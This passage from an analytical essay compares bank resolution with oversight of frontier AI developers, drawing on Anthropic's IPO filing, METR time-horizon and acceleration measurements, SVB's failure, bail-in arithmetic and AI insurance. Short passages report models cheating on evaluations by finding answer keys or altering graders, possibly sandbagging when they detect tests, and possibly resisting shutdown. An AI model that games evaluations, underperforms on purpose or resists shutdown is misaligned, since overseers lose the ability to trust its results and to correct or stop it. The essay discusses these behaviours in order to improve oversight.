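The last section's example of a thriving but dangerous developer was imaginary. Applying it to real companies assumes that danger tends to grow with success and that someone can measure the danger before it does harm. Until recently, people argued about the first assumption with hardly any audited numbers, but Anthropic's stock market filing now allows a rough check. The second assumption is harder to check. A bank's capital ratio is the usual standard for a clear trigger, but capital ratios worked badly as triggers in March 2023.

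### Revenue beside capability

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Auditors must check the annual accounts in such a filing, but they usually don't audit the quarterly ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) lists annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that a week after the first filing, Anthropic added its results for the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.96 billion.

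These accounts also allow a check on the rougher "run-rate" revenue figures that Anthropic had announced earlier. Run-rate revenue is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic put its run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $5 billion by August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Its sales for July to September 2025 were $1.38 billion, or about $5.5 billion a year, so the August figure was about right.

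The table lists Anthropic's revenue alongside findings, with their dates, about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Some quarterly figures come from subtracting one published total from another.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Capability finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $0.79bn | 109% | Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, unable to rule out that it could help people make weapons of mass destruction |
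| Jul–Sep 2025 | $1.38bn | 76% | OpenAI treats its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, as a precaution |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.05bn | 48% | METR finds that Claude Opus 4.5 can do some tasks that take people nearly five hours |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.73bn | 132% | Claude Opus 4.6 continues Anthropic's earlier trend |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% | Claude Mythos Preview scores well above that trend |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and starts its release on 3 September |

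The trend in the table uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's calculation that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, which put it about five months ahead. The next release, Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the trend.

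OpenAI's record is less complete. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) puts its annual revenue run rate at $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and gives outside estimates of $15 billion to $20 billion for the end of 2025. OpenAI has not filed public accounts, and Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* puts its expected stock market listing in 2027. Press figures for its 2026 revenue come from unnamed sources. OpenAI's revenue and capability both rose steeply, but there is too little data to say much about how closely they moved together.

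Even for Anthropic, the match between revenue and capability is less impressive than it looks, because any two things that grow quickly for two years will line up on a chart. A better test is whether they also slow down together, and in the third quarter of 2026 they did not. Revenue growth fell to 47%, and Anthropic went back to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the same months, the company finished training some of its most capable models, which had no customers because it kept them for internal use.

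The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, sales depend on how a model compares with its competitors rather than on its absolute capabilities, which determine how dangerous it is. A developer could therefore lose customers while its models were becoming more dangerous, because a rival's had improved faster.

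Profit is an even worse guide than revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The notes became more valuable because the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. A supervisor who applied a bank's profit indicator without checking what caused the loss would have thought the company was in desperate trouble, even though most of the loss resulted from its success.

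### How success might feed danger

The simplest link between danger and commercial success is that customers pay for the same skill that makes a model dangerous. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits its growth to demand for its models and to products that do complex work, such as its coding tool Claude Code. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models. A model that can find a fault in a customer's program can probably find one in somebody else's, and OpenAI started releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical. The accounts support the claim that better models sell, but they don't show that customers are paying for the dangerous abilities, because Anthropic doesn't break down its revenue by ability. A customer might pay just as much for a coding model that refused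 to attack anything.

Wide use could also raise the danger by giving a faulty or misused model more chances to do harm. By September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's products over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Customers from the previous year were spending about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This would raise R, the measure of reach in Mehta's formula. But spending is a poor measure of possible damage, since a thousand firms drafting emails create less risk than one firm letting a model run a power station. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test, with no customer involved. The figures suggest that exposure is growing, but they don't measure harm per use.

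Sales also pay for the next model, and the evidence for this is much better. Anthropic plans to reinvest its revenue in research, staff and computing. In the first half of 2026 its computing bill was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. By June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so customers are now paying for most of the work. However, METR, which reviewed the company's internal data in the autumn, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. It attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI itself. Revenue could still have contributed, because running thousands of AI research assistants also takes chips, but METR's finding doesn't show how much.

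Revenue can also make it harder to stop. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion falls due within a year of September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Some agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. Common Dreams reports that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total could not be cancelled, and argues that such commitments, together with quarterly reporting to shareholders, work against any pause. Revenue makes these contracts possible because suppliers and lenders expect sales to continue.

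Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If all sales stopped, it could pay the first year's $70 billion in commitments and have about $62 billion left. The remaining commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, so by a rough calculation the money would run out after about eighteen months, even ignoring wages. By this measure Anthropic could easily afford a pause of a few weeks, but a long shutdown would turn a safety problem into a solvency problem of the kind banks plan for. The trouble would come sooner if big clients left for good, since the five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports the company's warning that many large clients have no long-term contract.

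Investors' reaction to a pause is harder to predict than Common Dreams implies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Soon afterwards the company announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and the delay did not affect any product on sale. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share, so outside shareholders could not simply vote down a pause. For now at least, the contracts constrain the company more than its shareholders do.

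### Two banks that passed their tests

If AI developers' accounts reveal little about danger, the alternative is to measure the danger directly. Bank ratios, which people who doubt that this can work often hold up as the contrast, can also miss danger. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), one of the largest American banks to fail, passed its capital tests until the end. At the close of 2022, ten weeks before regulators shut it down, it reported a common equity ratio of about 15% and a leverage ratio of about 8%, both well inside the top category.

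The problem was SVB's long-term government-backed bonds, which it had bought when interest rates were low and which lost market value when rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its equity if it says it will hold the bonds until they mature. SVB had about $15 billion of these losses and about $16 billion of equity. *Being ready for cross-border resolution* (Cull, 2026), an article for the Bank of England, gives its total assets as $212 billion, so equity was about 7.5% of assets in the official accounts. With the losses included, equity would have been about $1 billion on $197 billion of assets, or 0.5%.

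This crude calculation ignores tax and the details of how regulators define capital, but 0.5% is well below the 2% that starts the regulator's 90-day clock. The same bank on the same day was either comfortably capitalized or close to failure, depending on one accounting convention. The official figure, which everybody could agree on, was the wrong one to watch.

SVB collapsed faster than any 90-day deadline. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the following morning they had asked for about $100 billion more. Cull adds that the run spread to SVB's British subsidiary, which lost £2.9 billion, or 30% of its deposits, in one day, although it did not have the problem that caused its parent to fail.

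Regulators have a separate measure for sudden withdrawals, the liquidity coverage ratio. It divides the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds by the money it could expect to lose in 30 days of severe stress, and large banks must usually keep it at 100% or more. American rules exempted SVB, but the Federal Reserve estimated after the bank failed that it would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 under the full rule.

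Credit Suisse was subject to the rule and passed. Its liquidity ratio averaged 144% in the last quarter of 2022, and its common equity ratio was 14.1%. The liquidity ratio had fallen from 192% one quarter earlier, so the drop was more informative than the level. Customers then withdrew CHF67 billion in the first quarter of 2023, according to Cull, and the bank needed CHF168 billion in emergency liquidity, the most any single bank has ever received. Authorities did have some warning, and British officials had been helping to plan for a possible failure since the outflows began in October 2022, without waiting for a ratio to fall below its minimum.

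In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, explains why this can happen. Regulators want to limit the risk that a bank fails, but nobody can measure that risk directly. They use substitutes such as capital and liquidity, and rely on supervisors to notice when a bank's real risk no longer matches these measures. Tarullo thinks supervisors fell badly short at SVB and that similar lapses may keep happening, partly because outsiders cannot easily check how well a supervisor is doing. So people can agree that a bank has crossed a trigger, but crossing it is not a reliable sign that the bank is about to fail.

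### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is probably the closest thing AI has to a capital ratio. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

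One model can have very different horizons, depending on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50% horizon of 289 minutes, and k describes how steeply success falls. The two published readings give a k of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length.

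The same curve gives a 20% horizon of about 52 hours. This is an extrapolation into a range where METR had little data, and METR attributed the upper end of its uncertainty range, more than 20 hours, to noise. The choice of success rate still matters for safety, because a business that wants dependable work cares about the 27-minute figure, while an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once would care more about the 52-hour one. No framework has settled which figure a capability threshold should use.

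In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but finds it odd to define a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's ability by the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for a machine, and tasks that people do quickly are not always easy for one. The unit may still be good enough for following a trend, so long as it rises when models become more useful or dangerous, but that is a much weaker justification for a law that closes a company when its models reach a certain number of hours.

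The measured trend can also change when the tasks do. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, puts the new growth rate at about tenfold a year. Estimates of when progress sped up also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on Epoch's own index, and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's horizons. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Anthropic's version of the index and Epoch's also gave different results for recent progress. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

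Cheating has made the readings even harder to interpret. A model cheats on a test when it gets the right score by forbidden means, such as finding the answer key or altering the program that marks its work. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored. The estimate is lower if cheated runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

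Neither way of scoring is obviously right. Cheating should count as failure when testing whether a model can do honest software work, but it may be the most relevant skill when testing whether the model might break out of a test environment. Banks have the same problem, since SVB's equity changed by a factor of about fifteen under a different accounting convention. However, bank regulators had chosen one convention that applied to everybody, while nobody has chosen a scoring convention for GPT-5.6 Sol.

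### When a test cannot settle the matter

An AI model can behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a bank's balance sheet doesn't change because an examiner is looking at it, though the bank's managers might act differently. A model's ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mentioned during tests that it was being tested. A model that recognized a test might behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

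METR tried to check for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR used another AI system to read through GPT-5's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. The method is sensible, but it depends on the model writing down what it is really doing, the reviewing system noticing problems, and the developer answering accurately. Bank examiners also depend on documents from the bank, but lying to them is a crime.

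Developers often respond to this uncertainty by announcing that they cannot rule out a capability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra in August 2026, about three and a half weeks before it rated the model Critical. Under this approach, the developer has to act unless it can show that the model is safe. Europe's "failing or likely to fail" test for banks serves a similar purpose by letting an authority act on a forecast.

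A "cannot rule out" finding is a good trigger in one respect, since it needs no precise score. But it can reflect ignorance as well as danger. A careful developer with demanding tests might be unable to rule out much, while a careless one with easy tests could declare its model safe. If the finding brings expensive duties, the careless developer has the advantage. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to decide what counts as ruling out a danger.

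### METR's autumn at Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment of an AI developer so far is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR tried to measure how fast the whole company was progressing, rather than test a single model. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, it studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and computing credits.

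According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

This result depends heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are included. He also gives a wider range for the speed-up, from about 1.3 to 3 times. A bank supervisor would expect the important information to be inside the firm. But anyone can download a bank's quarterly accounts, whereas outsiders learned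 about these three models only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

Employees using the most capable internal model gave much higher estimates. In informal polls and interviews, they put their productivity, on average, at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a 1.9-fold speed-up, though the two figures measure different things, since research also needs chips and finished experiments.

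An earlier trial also gives reason to distrust such estimates. *Not So Fast* (Second Thoughts, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff in 2026, but people may well still misjudge their own speed. METR's 1.9 is better evidence than the 12 because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of how hard a job would have been.

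The review shows that a good measurement can leave open whether a trigger has been met, even among people who broadly agree about the facts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from her reading of the report and the policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a separate company analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy.

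Outsiders cannot easily settle it either, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a better excuse than a bank would have for hiding its losses, but it is still awkward that Anthropic both makes the redactions and decides whether it has crossed the line.

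### How much clearer bank triggers really are

Part of the contrast still holds. The 2% threshold for banks has had a fixed legal meaning since the early 1990s, so a bank, its regulator and a newspaper can all use the same definition. AI tests become outdated much faster. Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, which researchers built in early 2025 because models had nearly maxed out an earlier test. The best score was 13.4% at launch and 44.7% by early 2026. There is no obvious way to convert a score on one test into a score on the next, so a law that named a score today might soon refer to a test that every model passes.

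The claim that bank triggers give better warning is much weaker. SVB's ratios were based on past values, although the danger lay in current ones, and they were still in the top category the day before the run. AI readings are also late, but because development continues while evaluators work. METR studied Anthropic for about 11 weeks, and if the company was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, it made about 21 weeks of progress at the old pace in that time. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety work.

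Law could close some of the gap. Risk weights and the treatment of bond losses are conventions that bank regulators agreed on after long argument. An AI regulator could likewise set a success rate, decide how to score cheating, require tests on internal models and name an outside body to do the measuring. It would have to revise those choices every year or so, which bank regulators rarely need to do. If such a rule had existed in June 2026, METR might still have published three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol, but everyone would have known beforehand which of them counted.

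## The theory of losses: what bank resolution repairs and what it cannot

Even if a trigger works and a resolution authority takes over a failing bank, somebody has to bear the loss. The authority can decide who over a weekend, because a bank's debts are legal claims, which a legal decision can reduce or convert. A legal decision cannot undo the physical harm or theft an AI system might cause, such as a wrecked building, a death or a stolen file.

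### A bail-in, step by step

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans. It owes 80 to depositors and 12 to investors who hold its bail-in debt, which ranks behind the deposits. The remaining 8 is equity, the owners' share. Then borrowers default and the bank loses 15.

| | Before | After the loss | After the write-down | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
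| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in debt | 12 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | −7 | 0 | 5 |

The authority first takes control of the bank and, if the shares are listed, suspends trading in them, according to FMA Liechtenstein's *Principles of bail in execution*. It then cancels the old shares, which covers 8 of the loss, and writes the debt down from 12 to 5, which covers the other 7. Finally, it turns the remaining 5 into new shares. The bank now has equity of 5 on assets of 85, about 5.9%, which would pass the 5% leverage test for the top American category, but its bad loans are no better than before. The old shareholders have lost everything, the bondholders have swapped a claim of 12 for shares worth 5, and the depositors have lost nothing.

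The conversion matters as much as the write-down, because without it the bank would reopen with no equity and depositors would bear the loss on the next bad loan. Britain's largest banks therefore have to hold enough equity and bail-in debt to absorb a loss and then rebuild their equity. Smith adds that the debt must have at least a year left to run, so that it is still available when the authority needs it. The bank in the example could lose about 16.7 and still reopen with equity of 4% of its assets. If it lost more than 20, the deposits would take losses too.

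A bail-in can also reduce the total loss because it avoids a hurried sale. If a liquidator had to sell the remaining 85 of loans quickly, the loans might fetch only 70. The depositors would then be 10 short and the bondholders would get nothing, so even the bondholders do better in the bail-in. In this example, the bondholders would have no claim under the rule that compensates creditors who end up worse off than in an insolvency.

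The prospect of a bail-in is also supposed to change behaviour before a bank fails. Investors who expect the state to rescue a bank lend to it too cheaply, which the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin 2015 Q3* (2015) describes as an artificially low cost of funding. Investors who know they will bear the losses have a reason to watch the bank. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* lists this market discipline as a benefit of resolution, alongside limiting the damage when a firm fails.

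### The same steps after an AI harm

Suppose an AI developer has the same balance sheet, with 80 of ordinary debts in place of the deposits. One of its agents ruins customers' property, and a court orders the company to pay 15. The company's debts rise, whereas the bank's assets fell, but an authority could take the same steps. It could cancel the 8 of shares, write off 7 of the bail-in debt and convert the other 5 into shares. The company would pay the victims 15 in cash and carry on with assets of 85 and equity of 5.

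AI developers don't have to issue bail-in debt, and a legislature would have to rank the victims ahead of the bondholders, but the theory doesn't rule out such a scheme. The analogy holds for damage of this size to things that money can replace. The bail-in only pays for the damage, so somebody would still have to deal with the faulty agent.

Suppose instead that the damage is 500. Even if the victims rank ahead of everybody else and the company's assets sell for the full 100, the victims get 20% of what they are owed. Shareholders, bondholders and ordinary creditors lose everything, and the victims bear the other 400 unless the state pays. If the victims rank equally with the company's other creditors, who are owed 92, they get about 17%. In practice they might get less, because much of a developer's value lies in models that nobody may want, or be allowed, to buy after a disaster.

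A large enough loss would defeat a bail-in at a bank too, but a loan cannot become worth less than zero, so a bank that only lends can lose no more than its assets. The damage an AI system does is not limited by the size of the company behind it. A small developer's model could in principle do as much harm as a large developer's, and the small developer's bail-in debt would cover much less of it.

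Money cannot repair a death, however much the developer has. Courts do award money for deaths, and the US Department of Transportation uses a figure of about $13 million per life when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. But the department's figure reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk to themselves, and a court's award goes to the relatives, so neither gives anything back to the person who died. The compensation rule for creditors depends on payment making them whole, as a payment of 7 does for a bondholder who has lost 7. Bills that list deaths and dollar damage as alternative triggers for stopping a system are reasonable, even though payment can repair only the dollar damage.

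### Limited liability when the damage exceeds the company

A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A Common Dreams article argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that the company's harms to others are insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. Since nobody can pay for a catastrophic harm afterwards, the article concludes that only advance regulation would work, such as licensing, independent testing and legal power to halt the activity.

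Limited liability also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose the company worth 100 could spend 3 on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a 500 disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save society 5 a year on average. The company can lose at most 100, so it would save only 1, and a company that cares only about money won't buy the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), whose title refers to people and firms with too little money to pay what a court would award against them.

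By the same calculation, the problem should shrink as a developer grows. A company worth 1,000 could lose the whole 500, so it would buy the safeguard. Anthropic's flotation was expected to value it at around $2 trillion, which gives its shareholders a great deal to lose. But a share price depends on expected future profits, so it would probably collapse after a disaster, just when the company had to raise money to pay its victims.

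Common Dreams would also make executives and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certified a model as safe without due care or overrode safety findings. Their personal wealth would cover very little of a bill of 500. But limited liability doesn't protect them from prison, so the threat could make them more careful even if it recovers no money. It might also make them reluctant to write down doubts about a model, which would harm everyone who relies on the company's records.

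### Why insurers are nervous

Insurance can cover a loss that is too big for the company that caused it, as long as insurers can afford it. But Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies have a strong incentive to list such risks, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. Still, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also discloses indemnities (promises to cover somebody else's losses) with no upper limit.

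Losses are hard to insure not only when they are large but also when they happen together. An insurer with 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of losing 1 unit in any year, can expect claims of about 100 units a year. If the losses are independent, claims will rarely exceed 130, so the insurer can safely charge each customer slightly more than 0.01. If all the customers run the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that hits them all at once, claims still average 100 a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and 10,000 in a bad one, which is about 100 years of premiums.

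Insurers also have little history from which to estimate that 1%. To protect themselves, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. They may not add each exclusion to every policy, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. Policies written for AI can also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude any system that the customer cannot explain, which might rule out most large language models.

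### The case for insuring AI anyway

According to a Bloomberg Law article, most AI accidents, such as an agent making unauthorised transactions or a robot injuring workers, could be severe without being catastrophic, and insurers may cover them. The article accepts that insurance would become largely irrelevant if the harm were civilisational in scale.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) point out that in the autumn of 2001 people considered terrorism uninsurable, and that the United States now has a working market for terrorism cover. A programme Congress created in 2002 requires certain insurers to offer this cover to businesses. After an attack, the insurers pay claims up to a deductible, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. If total insured losses stay below a limit set in law, the Treasury must recover much or all of that money through a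 surcharge on later premiums.

They most want to copy the programme's yearly "data call". The Treasury invents a detailed disaster, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Participation is compulsory for all but the smallest insurers, and more than 90% of the relevant firms respond. Estimated losses from one modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

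A similar exercise for AI would have some estimates to start from, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease does much the same damage whether or not an AI system helped to cause it. Carpenter and colleagues also think that asking underwriters to price each scenario would make discussions of doom somewhat calmer. They concede the main objection, that an AI disaster could be global and set off further disasters, so a programme big enough to cover it might have little in common with the one for terrorism.

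The analogy also breaks down because the data call produces only the cost of an imagined event, and an insurer also needs the probability to set a premium. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that a frontier model helps someone attack a power grid next year. The exercise would still be worth a few million dollars, if only because it would show how far the losses from a disaster would exceed the money available. Anthropic's $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover only a little over half of the losses in the nuclear scenario.

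A federal backstop would leave taxpayers with the top slice of the loss, which bail-in was designed to avoid. Catastrophe bonds, which Carpenter and colleagues mention as another writer's proposal, come closer to bail-in. Investors lend money and lose it if a specified disaster happens. A government could in principle require a developer to back enough of these bonds to match the damage its models might do, however little the company itself is worth. That would cover the unpaid 400 in the example. It would also give investors a reason to watch the developer's safety work, since they would lose their money if it failed. If the harm were irreversible, the bonds could only pay the survivors.

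### Selling the firm, or running it for a while

A resolution authority can also sell a failing bank to a healthy one. This works because a larger bank can absorb losses that would make a smaller one insolvent. A loss of 15 wipes out a bank with equity of 8 but uses less than a tenth of the equity of a bank with 200. The authority can transfer some or all of the business, and British rules let it add a payment to rebuild the capital, as the Bank of England explains in announcing its new guide to such transfers.

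An AI model that can attack computer systems keeps that ability when a richer company buys its weights. A sale might still make the model safer if the original developer had been careless and the buyer had tighter security and better monitoring. But the authority would have to choose the buyer for its safeguards, whereas the buyer of a failed bank mostly needs money.

When a bank account moves to another bank, the first bank no longer owes the customer anything. But weights are files, so a company that sells them may also keep a copy. Perez describes how the US Federal Trade Commission faced this problem in 2021, when it ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The commission relied on the company's written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied. Perez argues that outsiders can't readily check that a model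 is gone, and that further training can make a descendant of it hard to recognise. A regulator with permanent access to the company might check this better than a court that issues a single order.

If no buyer appears, the authority can run the business itself through a bridge bank. The nearest proposal for AI is in Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). It responds to doubts about whether the leading laboratories will ever make lasting profits, so, like a bridge bank, it mainly addresses financial failure, in this case companies running out of investors. If the government took over a company because its model was dangerous, keeping the service going would mean running the model that might need to be stopped.

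A government could instead take over a model to guard it, promising to keep the weights secure and not to run them. This would remove the commercial pressure to resume. But the government might find its own uses for such a powerful system, so someone outside the government would need to check that the model was not being run.

### Keeping going and stopping

All these tools are meant to keep the bank operating. A bank can reopen on Monday with the same bad loans because its new equity protects depositors while the business is being fixed. New equity would not make a dangerous AI model safer, so a safety shutdown has to stop the activity first, and the developer has to fix the problem before resuming it.

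The modified insolvency for smaller banks is closer to a shutdown. Smith explains that the Bank of England may use it if a bank provides few payment accounts and its failure is unlikely to disrupt the wider system. Depositors get their money or an account elsewhere, and the rest of the business ends. The authorities therefore let a bank close when outsiders no longer need it. The equivalent for AI would be a model that few people depend on, or one that the developer has replaced with a safer version before switching it off.

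Separability (the ability to cut off one part of a service while the rest keeps running) makes the conflict less severe for large developers. A company could withdraw its newest model and move customers to last year's. This works only if the danger is in the new model alone. It would not help if the problem were the company's security, or if thieves had already copied the weights.

A model with published weights is even harder to shut down, because an order to the developer doesn't stop the copies other people are running. A court can cancel a bank's debt everywhere at once because the debt exists only as far as the law recognises it, but copies of a file exist whatever the court decides. The authority can still limit the damage by acting against large computing providers or restricting the use of the model, but it can't undo the publication.

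An AI system might also act to prevent its own shutdown. Anthropic warns in its filing that models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Perez found any resistance in only two of the 1,213 incidents he studied. One involved a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other a chatbot that kept raising a political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is much like a capable system evading its operators, so these incidents are little evidence of how likely that is. People resist bail-ins too. Smith expects creditors and shareholders to challenge the authority's decisions, but they do so in court, after the write-down has taken effect, and compensation can correct any mistake. Perez recommends that the mechanism for stopping an AI agent should work independently of that agent.

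### Banking crises also cost lives

People also die as a result of banking crises, so the contrast between financial and physical harm is too simple. In *Can a bank crisis break your heart?* (2008), David Stuckler, Christopher Meissner and Lawrence King compared deaths from heart disease across countries between 1960 and 2002. They estimated that a system-wide banking crisis raises the death rate from heart disease by 6.4% in rich countries (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 10.2%), after allowing for economic change and population age. The estimate for poor countries was nearly four times as large.

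These are statistical associations, and other research complicates them. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), Christopher Ruhm found that total deaths in American states tended to fall when unemployment rose, although suicides increased. Ruhm studied ordinary downturns, which can be much milder than a banking collapse, so both findings could be right. The size of the harm is uncertain, but frozen accounts and lost jobs very likely damage some people's health.

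The deaths in a banking crisis come from the disruption that follows a bank's failure, and resolution is meant to prevent that disruption. An authority that reopens the bank on Monday may save lives even though it deals only in money. With a dangerous AI system, people may die before anyone has decided to intervene, and the authority can then only prevent further deaths. In one of the stops in Perez's collection, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. The order may well have prevented a third crash, but it came too late for the people on the first two flights.

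This reply also matters for shutdown planning, because switching off an AI system can cause indirect deaths too. A hospital that depends on a model to triage patients needs another way to do it when the model is switched off. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe their users a defined minimum service during an interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. An authority that may have to order a shutdown should also plan how it would work without the systems it shuts down.

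### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Another reply is that much AI harm is financial, so bank-style methods would suit it. Perez's study offers a rough check. He took his incidents from the AI Incident Database as of May 2026 and left out 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents independently.

In 632 incidents, a stop had been possible but either the authority or the technology was missing. The table groups these incidents by kind of harm.

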